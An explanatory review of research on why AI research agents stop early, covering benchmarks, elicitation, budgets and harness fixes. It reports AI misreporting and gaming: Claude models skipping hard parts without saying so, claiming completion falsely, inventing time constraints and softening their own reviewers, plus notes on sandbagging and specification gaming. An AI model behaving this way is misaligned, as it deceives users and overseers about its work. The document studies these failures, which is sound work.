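# Testing whether an AI assistant's shallow research comes from inability or from a trained habit

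## What shallow research is and how an experiment can find its cause

AI research assistants, or deep research agents, are language models with a search tool. Given a question, an agent writes queries, reads the results, and eventually stops searching and writes an answer, usually with citations. Research is shallow when it ends before the evidence supports the answer, because the agent ran too few searches, opened too few sources or checked too little of what it found. Depth is the amount of relevant checking in a run, which experimenters measure in searches, pages opened, claims verified or evidence recovered. Agents often stop with most of their permitted searches unused, for reasons that aren't obvious. Researchers have tried to find the cause by changing one thing about a run, such as the instructions or the search limit, and checking whether the agent researches more deeply and answers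 better.

One of the 100 research tasks in the *DRNoise* (2026) benchmark asked for the code name of a particular experiment at a particular temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could run up to 100 searches but ran two. Both returned the same five documents: four genuine records and one planted summary, which gave the answer as Silver Larch. The genuine records matched archive keys to code names, but none linked the experiment to an archive key, so the answer could still have been either Silver Larch or Blue Heron. GPT-5.4 answered Silver Larch. In a paired run with the same question and records but no planted summary, it searched four times and correctly answered Blue Heron.

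The benchmark's creators picked this case by hand as an illustration, but the results over all 100 tasks show the same pattern. Planting one summary per task cut GPT-5.4's mean number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of runs that retrieved a complete chain of evidence fell from 45 to 16.

### Four possible causes

Four explanations could fit a run like this, and more than one can hold at once.

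The agent may be unable to check further, perhaps because it cannot think of a query that would settle the matter or cannot combine the records it finds. This seems to be true of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, which solved only 13% of the tasks on the same benchmark even when the collection contained no false summary. Its failures when a false summary is present therefore provide little evidence about its stopping habits. GPT-5.4 solved about 82% of the tasks without a false summary, so inability is a weak explanation of its errors.

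Or the agent may not recognise that it should check. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, separates "awareness failure", where a model misses a constraint, from "compliance failure", where it notices the constraint but carries on. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between noticing and acting can be. Its agents used a search tool deliberately broken to return irrelevant paragraphs, and they called those results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Answering from memory would often have worked. Claude Haiku 4.5, when forced to answer at that point, was right on 114 of 284 questions. These agents searched too long, which is the opposite of shallow research, but they show that an agent's assessment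 of its evidence need not determine when it stops, and this probably applies to shallow research too.

A third possibility is that the budget or the product limits the agent. A budget is the limit on searches, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money for a run. The product's harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, and a longer time budget closed most of the gap between them. The slower harness had looked less capable mainly because it ran out of time.

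Finally, training may have left the agent with a habit of stopping early. Developers usually cap the length of each practice attempt to save money, and Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested how such a cap affects a model after training. They trained small models on mathematics and gave zero reward to any attempt that hit the cap without an answer. Qwen3.5-4B, trained under a cap of about 4,000 tokens, beat the original model by 34.8 percentage points on competition problems when both had 4,000 tokens. When both had 64,000 tokens, it trailed by 30.2 points, and its answers averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original.

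That looks like a pure stopping habit until one reads the follow-up. The group deleted the trained model's final answer, appended the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. At the 64,000-token budget its accuracy on the competition problems did not move. Training had apparently changed what the model could do with more room as well as how much room it took, so habit and inability can have the same origin. (The experiment concerns the length of reasoning, and whether web searching behaves the same way is a separate matter.)

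A transcript alone rarely shows which of these causes is responsible. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max ended a full research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, and it announced that it was ready for the next instruction. The same log could have resulted if the experiment was beyond the model's ability, if the model mistook the task for a conversation and expected a person to reply, or if training had taught it to hand back control early.

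### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Capability is what a system can do under the best conditions anyone has tried, while propensity is what it tends to do by default. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the difference mathematically. In the model, more capability always raises the chance of success on a task, along an S-shaped curve. A propensity helps only within a certain range, and the chance of success falls on either side of it. An agent's tendency to stop searching fits this pattern, since an agent that stops too readily gives unsupported answers and one that never stops uses up its whole budget on a search tool that isn't working.

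Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also warn that counting how often a behaviour occurs can mix propensity with capability when tasks vary in difficulty. An agent that searches little on hard questions may be settling for an early answer, or it may not know how to continue. They dealt with this by building tasks so easy that ability could not limit performance. That approach doesn't work for research questions, because the ones that need many searches tend to be hard.

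Elicitation means changing prompts, tools or budgets to bring out ability that the default run does not show. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim describes only a test configuration unless it explains what elicitation was used. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which changing the elicitation affected scores on some agent tasks far more than changing the model version did.

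Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it has this belief, experimenters will observe default behaviour that users never see. A habit of stopping early differs from sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability on purpose. A higher score after elicitation doesn't show which of the two caused the original low score, because *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that elicitation sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing.

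### Research as a search that the agent ends

*DRNoise* supplies a notation that makes the four causes easier to keep separate. After $t$ searches the agent has a history $H_t$, which contains the question, its queries so far and the text they returned. From that history it either issues another query, drawn from the set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible queries, or stops:

$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad u_t \in \mathcal{Q} \cup \{\text{stop}\}, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le B$$

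Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy for querying and stopping, $\tau$ is the number of searches it has made when it stops, and $B$ is the most it may make. A separate rule, $\rho$, turns the final history into an answer. *Seer* (2026), which concerns small research agents that run on a user's own device, describes much the same process. In each round the agent calls tools or submits, and the run ends when it submits or the budget runs out. In the Silver Larch case, $\tau$ was 2 and $B$ was 100.

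If a tight budget is the cause, the agent keeps searching until the budget runs out ($\tau = B$). If the cause is inability, its queries return nothing useful, or $\rho$ cannot put the records together. Failure to recognise the need for checking and a trained habit of stopping are both part of the agent's policy $\pi$, so a count of searches cannot distinguish them. Some experimenters therefore also ask the agent for its judgments or examine its internal activations.

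The notation also shows why a larger budget may do nothing. Suppose that refuting a false claim takes $m$ pieces of evidence in sequence, that each search turns up the next piece, and that before each search the agent stops with probability $s$. It then gathers all the pieces with probability $(1-s)^m$, for every budget of at least $m$ searches. With $s = 0.2$ and $m = 4$ that is 0.41, whether the agent may search 10 times or 1,000. If a search finds the next piece only with probability $p$, an unlimited budget still leaves the chance at

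$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^m$$

which comes to about 0.20 when $p$ is one half and the other numbers stay the same. *DRNoise* proves this as the worst case for agents that stop no more often than $s$ and make progress at least as often as $p$. Nobody has estimated $s$ or $p$ for a real model in this way, and a real agent's readiness to stop surely changes with what it has read. Still, the algebra makes the practical point that raising $B$ tests only one of the four causes. An agent that stopped at 2 out of 100 did not need permission for search number 101.

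### Capability as a curve over compute

A budget that does limit the agent raises another problem, because the score then depends on the budget the tester chose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, treats capability as a curve of success against the computation an agent may use on a task. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives examples from simulated hacking. About 8% of the tasks in one suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

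The technical paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, turns "still rising" into a number. It takes the score $y$ at the cap and at half the cap, and scales the difference to a tenfold increase in tokens:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when it falls below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Results differ a lot by subject. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, with a wide spread. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all the models levelled off within the usual token budget. *When Agents Slow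 Down* (2026) reports steady improvement from 100,000 to 100 million tokens across four agent systems and four benchmarks, although the gain from each further step eventually shrinks.

McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best submission, so their curves cannot fall even when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, as happened on HealthBench. The curves therefore measure what a model can achieve, which may be better than what a user would receive.

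The other feature concerns plateaus, which can result from $\pi$. If an agent ends its own search after a few queries, its curve stays flat however large the budget is. McFadyen and colleagues reduced this problem by prompting the model to refine its answer or try another approach after each submission that didn't end the run, and by ending a run early if three submissions in a row had the same meaning. Even so, they caution that weak growth can come from the test protocol rather than from a limit of the model.

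### What the outcome of a test can show

An experiment on shallow research changes one condition, keeps the question fixed, and compares research depth and answer quality with those of the default run. Measuring only one is a common weakness, because extra searches may not improve the answer, and the answer may improve for other reasons.

| Depth | Answer quality | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Deeper checking was available, and the default run did not use it |
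| Rises | Does not rise | The extra work was unproductive |
| Does not move | Any result | Inconclusive about deeper checking |

Zhang and colleagues give a clear example of unproductive work. Several of their smaller models, once told how many actions they had, waited until the last one to answer. When the budget doubled from eight actions to sixteen, those models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many tool calls on the broken source, but succeeded no more often. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an external loop prevented agents from finishing after one shallow pass. The agents searched more, and one of them returned to its original answer.

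If quality improves while depth stays the same, the change has probably altered how the agent used what it had already read. Agents do sometimes fail to use evidence they have found. In another *DRNoise* case, GPT-5.4 searched nine times, compared with five in the paired run, and received a record showing that a supplier had delivered late. It still named that supplier as the one with the perfect delivery record.

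In the table, success under a changed condition shows that the system can do the task, but failure does not show that it cannot, since a different prompt, tool or budget might have worked. Psychologists make a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording. It adds that one success does not establish a capacity either. A single success could be luck, so McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its independent attempts solve it.

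Repeated failure at a task can be poor evidence that a model is unable to do it. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in simulated online stores that promoted and ranked products against the buyer's interest. In the hardest version, with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to buy the best product in all 50 runs, and every run stopped on page 1. With the store's steering switched off and the catalogue unchanged, it succeeded 90% of the time. The neutral ranking may have required less searching, but success also rose to 80% with the steering on when a new harness made the agent pin down the user's objective before browsing and verify its choice before buying.

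Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with the harness. This suggests that the model lacked the ability, though a low score doesn't prove it. Further training on runs that followed the same procedure raised its score to 22.9%.

### When an instruction supplies the ability

The 80% also needs careful interpretation because the harness included instructions on how to shop well, so the score partly measures the quality of a procedure the agent didn't devise. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between training that makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely and training that extends the set of behaviours it can reach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes a similar distinction between surfacing a latent ability and teaching a new one. The same distinction applies to prompts. Adding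 "Be thorough" encourages the agent to do more of what it already knows how to do, while adding "Check the summary against the shipping ledger" supplies an idea it was missing.

*DRNoise* tried both kinds of instruction on GPT-5.4, which by default gave 12 correct answers out of 100 with the false summaries in place. A generic instruction to verify the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching past the first plausible answer raised that to 28. Two other instructions, which warned that a summary might state an answer directly and told the agent to prefer the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. These two prompts describe the trap, and an agent on the open web gets no such description, so 28 is a better estimate than 67 of the unused ability that a plain request for care brings out. The higher scores show only that GPT-5.4 can check the underlying records once someone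 has told it which kind of document to distrust.

In a further condition, GPT-5.4 received all the original records at once and did not have to search. It answered all 100 questions correctly, and 91 of 100 when the false summary was included among the records. So combining the evidence was rarely the obstacle. This does not show that the model could have found the evidence unaided, because the experimenters supplied it. *DRNoise* tests a generic prompt that asks for extra work without naming the trap. A sharper design would also include a prompt that names the trap but requests no additional work, and compare the results.

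### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent answers 100 research questions under its default settings and gets 40 right. It gets 55 right when the only change is an added instruction to be thorough. The instruction turns 20 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 15 points.

The usual check for paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the 25 questions whose outcome flipped and leaves out the 75 whose outcome stayed the same. If the instruction made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would be about 0.004. So the instruction very probably raised accuracy.

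Some of the 20 recoveries would probably have happened without the instruction, because language models can give different answers each time they run. The experimenter therefore needs a control run that repeats the default with nothing added. Suppose that in the control run the agent correctly answers 8 of the 60 questions it first got wrong. Then roughly 8 of the 20 recoveries can be attributed to repetition alone, and about 12 to the instruction.

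The figure of 12 is smaller than the net gain of 15 because it leaves out losses, and chance can also turn right answers wrong. If the control run also lost 8 of the 40 questions that had been right, it would again finish with 40. The thorough run lost only 5, so it would have prevented about 3 losses in addition to its 12 extra recoveries. Several control runs would estimate these figures more reliably than one, since a count of 8 could easily have been 5 or 11.

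If the agent also ran more relevant searches under the instruction, the result belongs in the top row of the table. It means that on about 12 of the 60 failed questions, the agent could have checked more deeply but didn't. That conclusion would be weaker if the instruction contained a tip about where to look. The agent still got 40 of the 60 questions wrong under the instruction. Some of those may be beyond the model, and others may need a stronger intervention than one sentence in a prompt.

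## Telling the assistant to be thorough

The simplest intervention is to tell the agent to do the whole job. That helped GPT-5.4 on the short search tasks in *DRNoise*, but longer tasks give an agent more chances to stop early. The most detailed account of trying to prevent this with instructions is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He wrote that on large tasks that are hard to check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often stopped before they had finished and then claimed to be done.

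In one example, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project. He asked it to reproduce the paper on the reversal curse (the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A") and run some further tests. The model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the default prompts. Greenblatt told it that it was working autonomously and should complete the task thoroughly. But it often skipped substantial parts of the project or did less than he had asked, and didn't mention this in its report.

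The skipped parts were typically the harder ones, where the model was more likely to go wrong and a program couldn't easily check the result. The model usually gave no reason for skipping them. Most of the early stops came late in a run, towards the end of the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens and often stopped just before filling it. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens, and its early stops tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000, when it was not about to run out of room.

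### The countermeasures

Greenblatt next wrote strong instructions for the model to work thoroughly and overcome its bias toward stopping early. The instructions were in a skill, a file that the agent can load for a particular kind of task. The model often ignored them. This is a more demanding test than a plain "be thorough" because the instructions identify the habit the model should resist.

An exit checklist, which required the model to review whether it had completed its instructions before finishing, worked better. But the model would often go through part of the list, fix some of the problems it found, and skim the remaining steps without confirming that the fixes were complete. Greenblatt changed the rule so that the model had to return to the top of the list each time, and he needed fairly aggressive and repetitive wording before it complied. The model also tended to describe problems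 it could have fixed as limitations or future work. Insisting on fixes made this less common but did not eliminate it.

He then required the model to launch a reviewer, a separate instance of the AI that checked whether the first had followed its instructions, and this helped further. But when the reviewer reported that something was missing, the working model would cite time constraints that did not exist. It responded much more readily when a human user even hinted that a part still needed doing. A model that launched its own reviewer sometimes gave it instructions that led to a gentler review, and reviewers sometimes believed, based on the write-up, that the model had done work it had not done.

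Even then, the model did not follow the checklist well until Greenblatt added a stop hook, a part of the harness that runs when the agent tries to end. The hook kept sending the model back to the checklist until it output a fixed sentence saying, roughly, that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through every item. The model sometimes output this sentence when it was false, and the hook could not check whether the work had been done.

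Greenblatt also found that the models used a stated budget as an excuse to exit early. He suggests setting the budget very high, higher than he would otherwise want, and avoiding any wording that implies the model should hurry. If he is right, an experimenter who tells an agent its budget changes both how much work the agent can do and how likely it is to stop before reaching the limit.

Greenblatt's eventual setup relied less on instructions. An outer planning agent split the work into smaller tasks, reviewed each result, and created a new task for anything missing. Sometimes several agents attempted the same task in parallel and a reviewer picked the best attempt. Greenblatt says this mostly mitigated the early stopping but made the work slower and more bloated. In the worst cases, he estimates that measures tailored to the specific issue resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem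 and about 50% of another. Those measures also depended on his judgement of what was going wrong.

With Opus 4.6, a very thorough version of the checklist seemed to make results worse overall. The model spent too long working through the steps unproductively. Without a thorough checklist, it often skipped parts of the task for no good reason, and Greenblatt knew of no prompt that reliably produced something in between. He settled on a shorter list, with separate checks by other agents and often a new worker with an empty context window. Opus 4.6 could clearly do more steps on request, but the instruction didn't help it judge which steps were worth the time, and a long checklist gives every step equal weight.

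### Why training might produce this

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when a grader scores the attempt well. When a task is hard to check, the grader mostly sees how successful the result looks. He tentatively guesses that this rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, and for not saying so.

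A single grader could teach a model both to skip the hard part of a task and to leave the omission unmentioned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model succeeds at the hard part 60% of the time when it attempts it, and that any visible failure loses the reward. Suppose also that the grader notices only 20% of silent omissions. Skipping the part silently then earns the reward 80% of the time, compared with 60% for attempting it. Admitting the omission earns nothing, because the grader always notices it. Training would therefore favour skipping the part and saying nothing. Attempting it would earn more only if the grader caught more than 40% of silent omissions.

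Greenblatt also mentions simpler pressures that would reward finishing early. Training may have penalised length, or treated any attempt that overran the context window as a failure. The second fits his observation that Opus 4.5 often finished just before its window was full. He calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it is a jumble of learned habits more than a deliberate plan. He inferred all of this from behaviour, since he had no access to Anthropic's training records.

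Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a related behaviour under more controlled conditions in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built tasks on which a model can score highly by doing something the designer did not intend. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate. Measures applied when the model runs lowered the rate but did not eliminate the behaviour, which is close to what Greenblatt found with his checklists. Claude models had the lowest rates of those tested, so Greenblatt's focus on Claude shouldn't be read as a sign that other developers' models do better. However, exploiting a task's scoring is a different failure from stopping early, and the two may respond differently to training.

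### Which failures may be inability

Greenblatt says that for many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem is a lack of ability. When he gave a model a hard task with complicated constraints, it very often relaxed them. He thinks this was partly because the model didn't understand the constraints and partly because it didn't check whether its new approach was reasonable. The models were also poor at testing whether a finished program worked as a whole, even when he specifically asked them to. They may have avoided tests that could expose a failure, or they may have had bad judgement about how to test software.

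A failed code conversion shows how several causes can combine. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones, and it did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. Greenblatt then explicitly told the model to remove the old versions and use the new ones everywhere, but it did only part of the job and didn't mention the rest. He believes this happened partly because the tests called the old functions, and training may have punished the model for altering tests. If so, the model disobeyed him partly because of a different trained habit, avoiding changes to tests, which developers had good reason to want.

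The account is limited as evidence because it consists of one user's observations, with no counts of how often each measure worked. He added the measures cumulatively and doesn't describe running the same tasks with and without any one of them. His work also changed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes his comparison of the two models uncertain. He often ran the models unattended for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities, which he says probably makes the problems more common or more visible than in ordinary use.

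### Replies and later models

In a reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a commenter who identifies as probably one of the laboratory employees Greenblatt was arguing against agreed that current models underperform their potential. The commenter said the models follow habits that work well on tasks that are easy to verify, but try only superficially on tasks that are hard to evaluate. The commenter was less alarmed by this than Greenblatt, because learned habits seemed less frightening than strategic deception, which current models mostly do not show, and because Greenblatt's way of working seemed to bring the habits out more reliably than most uses do. Even so, the post persuaded the commenter that such behaviour was more common than they had believed.

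Another commenter broadly agreed with the employee, saying that the problem was real and observable and that developers were making progress on it, but more slowly than people were deploying models in high-stakes work. Greenblatt replied to the employee that he had once expected companies to train away obvious cheating before release, because he thought this would be fairly easy, and that he had been wrong. In a separate exchange, someone asked him whether the sloppiness came from a lack of competence or from the model aiming at something else, and he answered that today's models were "somewhere in between".

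A reader of the post on Redwood Research's own site raised a harder problem. A model that misrepresents its work and one that cannot judge its work produce the same false report. The reader added that noticing a missing ability is itself an ability, which current models largely lack. Telling a model to report every gap honestly doesn't solve this, because the model has to find the gaps first.

Other users described Opus 4.6 much as Greenblatt did. One found that it would identify the right fix for a design problem, declare it too large or too slow, and apply a quick patch instead. When the user forced it to undo the patch, it made the proper fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken. The same user had never seen it complete a refactor (a reorganisation of existing code) that touched more than about 100 places, even with the million-token window. Another commenter thought that Claude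 did its worst work once a task started to look impossible, and found that it helped surprisingly well to tell it that partial progress was valuable and that a failing test was useful information. If that observation holds up, demanding more effort may be the wrong instruction.

Individual users report conflicting experiences, though. Under a later post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a commenter argued that the writer gave too much weight to personal experience, and that Greenblatt's experience and the commenter's own suggested the opposite. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* has since developed the underlying idea, describing models that try to perform well only in ways someone can check.

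Anthropic released a new model a few days after Greenblatt's post. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* says that the model pays precise attention to instructions and devises ways to verify its output before reporting back. This is Anthropic's description of its own product, but one commenter on Greenblatt's post had tried the model and also found an improvement, particularly in its tendency to complete only part of a task. The commenter had heard from a supplier of training tasks that Anthropic had issued new rules against some of these behaviours at least a month before the post. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and he was more confident about unjustified early stops than about overselling. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists three Opus releases since 4.7, so his observations are about models that are now several versions old.

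### Reworded prompts and an outside loop

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Adithya Srinivasan and Devesh Paragiri compared prompts against an external check on a single scientific task. Their agent, Hermes, ran on GPT-5.5 with reasoning effort set to high. It had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. It could write one formula for the whole world, using only supplied inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, without region-specific rules or latitude and longitude.

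The study had three conditions. The first used an already demanding base prompt, which required the agent to reproduce the existing result, check candidates globally and by region, and keep logs. The second added a paragraph asking the agent to draw on mechanisms from other fields. In the third, a separate program monitored the run, which did not end when the agent wrote a final report. When the agent reached a decision and its result files were complete, the monitor sent a summary to a judge, another instance of GPT-5.5. The judge assessed whether the agent had met the task's terms, and the monitor then did nothing, sent a correction, or told the agent to continue.

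Under both prompts, the agent tended to accept the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. The added paragraph made it combine several mechanisms earlier in the run, but it stopped just as soon and the best results did not improve. The added paragraph asked for different ideas, not more searching, so the study did not test a direct request to continue and is only limited evidence against asking for thoroughness.

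The outside loop extended the search. In one run, it rejected work that looked finished and sent the agent back to try combinations of mechanisms it had missed. The agent still kept the original formula. The extra pass may have been wasted, or it may have confirmed a correct conclusion. A clean improvement may not exist, because the permitted inputs leave out causes of fire such as lightning and human ignition. In another run, the loop blocked the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline.

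The clearest success was a choice between two candidate formulas. One scored 0.6774 globally and the other 0.6767, a difference too small to mean anything. The higher-scoring formula lowered the score for boreal forest by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. The judge therefore rejected it, and the run accepted the other formula. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clean instance and leave open how often the loop changes an outcome. They also report that one of their strongest candidates came from a run without the loop.

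Their argument for an outside check rests partly on how agents work. An agent reads its prompt at the start, and the prompt can't restart it once it has stopped. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between written and enforced rules, although their agents were searching too long and the rule told them when to give up. When the rule appeared only in the prompt, two models followed it in part, scoring +0.09 and +0.08 on the group's measure. When the software enforced the same rule, those models scored +0.37 and +0.33. Two other models answered early regardless of how they had judged the evidence. In both studies, the written instruction had less effect than a harness that directly controlled when the agent stopped.

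### What an ignored instruction shows

A model that stops early after being told to be thorough may have a habit too strong for the instruction to overcome, or it may be bad at following instructions over a long run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that grasp the main request but lose track of its conditions and exceptions, and notes that the risk grows as they break the work into steps and restate the instructions. The premature stops in Greenblatt's runs came late, as this explanation would predict. But forgetting doesn't explain well what happened after he added the stop hook, because the hook repeated the demand just as the model tried to stop.

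Inability remains possible even when the agent ends the run itself, because an agent that has run out of ideas will also call "finish". *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and only 3% of those early finishes contained no work at all. *BABA-Bench* attributes the incomplete cases mainly to agents not finding the route to a solution, although the early finishes look like a habit of quitting.

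Misjudging how much work is left is another form of inability. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) found that seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 out of 1, each with roughly 20 minutes remaining. Because they stopped at nearly the same point, they may all have overlooked the same requirement, which an instruction to be thorough would not identify.

Only a later success by the same model can rule out inability. The user who made Opus 4.6 undo its quick patches then got the proper fix from it, so the model had been able to make those fixes but hadn't. The large refactors never succeeded, so inability remains possible there. When asked afterwards whether it finished, the model often says it did not, which suggests it could recognise that the work was incomplete but doesn't show whether it could have completed it.

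What a success shows also depends on what changed before it. If repeating the original instruction is enough, the model could do the work and had either lost track of the instruction or failed to act on it. If the model succeeds only after a planner divides the task, it may have been able to do each part but not to manage the whole. Greenblatt's final setup repeated the demands, divided the work, added reviewers and supplied fresh context windows, so its success can't be credited to any one of these changes. A cleaner test would repeat the instruction in half of a set of unfinished runs and, for each of the others, give the missing part to a new instance with an empty context window.

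## Telling an agent the task is solvable, and refusing to let it stop

In June 2026 Fulcrum Research, a group that studies agents on long tasks, ran an experiment that separated several of the measures Greenblatt had combined. The task had a score and a fixed amount of feedback, so the group could track how far each run got and how much feedback it used.

Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes the task, in which an agent must learn what earns a poem a high score from a hidden judge. The agent writes a prompt, which a smaller model (Claude Haiku 4.5) turns into poems on set topics. The judge (Opus 4.6) then scores each poem against a rubric that the agent can't see. Every score uses up one label from the agent's budget. The agent chooses how many poems to have scored in each batch, studies the results, and revises its prompt. When it decides it has finished, it submits a final prompt,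 which the experimenters test on new topics.

The rubrics reward features of style associated with particular poets, such as Milton. They give partial credit, so discovering one feature raises the score even if the agent misses the others. Some of the judges are harder to please than others, and the group therefore put the results on a common scale:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{rubric}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

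Here $S$ is the judge's average score for the agent's prompt, $S_{\text{none}}$ is the score with no guidance, and $S_{\text{rubric}}$ is the score when the rubric is visible. An agent that learns nothing gets about 0, and one that does as well as if it had read the rubric gets 1. (Scores above 1 are possible.)

Fulcrum found that frontier models did better with more labels but didn't use all the labels available to them. As the budget grew, they used more labels but a much smaller share of the budget. Claude Fable 5 beat the other models at small budgets, but it gained nothing from the largest budget and levelled off near Opus 4.6's performance.

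### Efficiency and propensity

The group describes each run by its efficiency and its propensity. Efficiency is the progress an agent makes per label, which is the slope of its score curve. Propensity is the number of labels it uses before it stops. The word usually has a broader meaning, what a system tends to do, so "label use" is a clearer name here.

If an agent starts from a score of $S_0$, makes progress at rate $e(x)$ after $x$ labels, and stops after $n$ labels, its score is

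$$S(n) = S_0 + \int_0^{n} e(x)\,dx$$

With a constant slope, the integral is $e \times n$, and doubling either quantity doubles the gain. Real curves flatten, so doubling $n$ adds less than doubling $e$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency halves every 2,000 labels. An agent that stops at 4,000 labels has made three quarters of all the progress available at its starting efficiency. Continuing to 8,000 would increase its gain by only a quarter, while doubling its efficiency throughout would still double it. Whether stopping early is a serious mistake therefore depends on how steep the curve was when the agent stopped.

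### The effect of saying that the task is learnable

Two of the changes were additions to the prompt. The first was a short learnability note telling the agent that it could learn the task from the feedback, that some prompt would average close to a perfect score (around 9 on the judge's scale), and that a prompt scoring around 4 was far from the best. The second was strategy advice to look for different kinds of hypothesis, examine high-scoring and low-scoring poems, run controlled comparisons and confirm promising results.

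The learnability note made a large difference. With 1,000 labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.133 without the note and 0.412 with it. The effect on Opus 4.6, the agent in most of the experiments, was smaller but still substantial, and it held across budgets.

At a budget of 10,000 labels, Opus 4.6 used fewer labels with the added prompt than without it and finished with a better score. It also generated about 1.3 times as many tokens, so it was thinking more about each batch of results. The added prompt combined the learnability note with the strategy advice, so the extra thinking can't be attributed to the note alone. Even so, the comparison shows that counting searches can miss shallow research, because an agent may run many tests and learn little from each.

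The group also tried a long addition to the system prompt that told the agent to really try and explained what that means, without referring to the poetry task. It had no positive effect. A manager agent that divided the budget among subordinates also failed, though the group cautions that a better version of either might work.

Other evidence shows that urging a model to try harder can work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on four writing tasks, with and without a passage stressing that the competition mattered and the model had to perform well. The passage improved the output in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Versions written with it won 76.8% of paired comparisons overall, including 84.0% for essays and 61.8% for translations. Models can already judge fairly well what makes an essay better, so they can use extra effort to improve it.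 The poetry agent had to find out what a particular judge preferred, and urging it to try harder didn't help with that.

### Four ways to stop an agent from finishing

The other changes were to the harness. In the "work harder" loop, the software saved each final submission and told the agent to keep exploring. With the submission gate, the software also saved the work, but it said the final evaluation would open only after the agent had used 95% of its labels. With the handoff, a submission ended the current agent and started a fresh one in the same workspace. The new agent received the saved prompt, its predecessor's summary and all the earlier results. The last change, context compaction, happened every 40,000 tokens, whether or not the agent had submitted. It condensed the agent's working history and kept only the most recent 5,000 or so tokens in full.

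The loop got little extra work out of the agents. In 13 of 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent eventually said it had reached a plateau or run out of options. It kept replying to the messages but requested no more scores, and on average more than half of the budget was left. One agent declared its prompt optimal after more than 60 experiments and 3,400 labels.

Those announcements were probably wrong about the task. Handoff and compaction produced the highest scores at this budget, so the same model could make further progress on it. But an agent in the loop may have been right that it had run out of ideas, because its context was full of its own failed attempts and each new message added only an order to continue.

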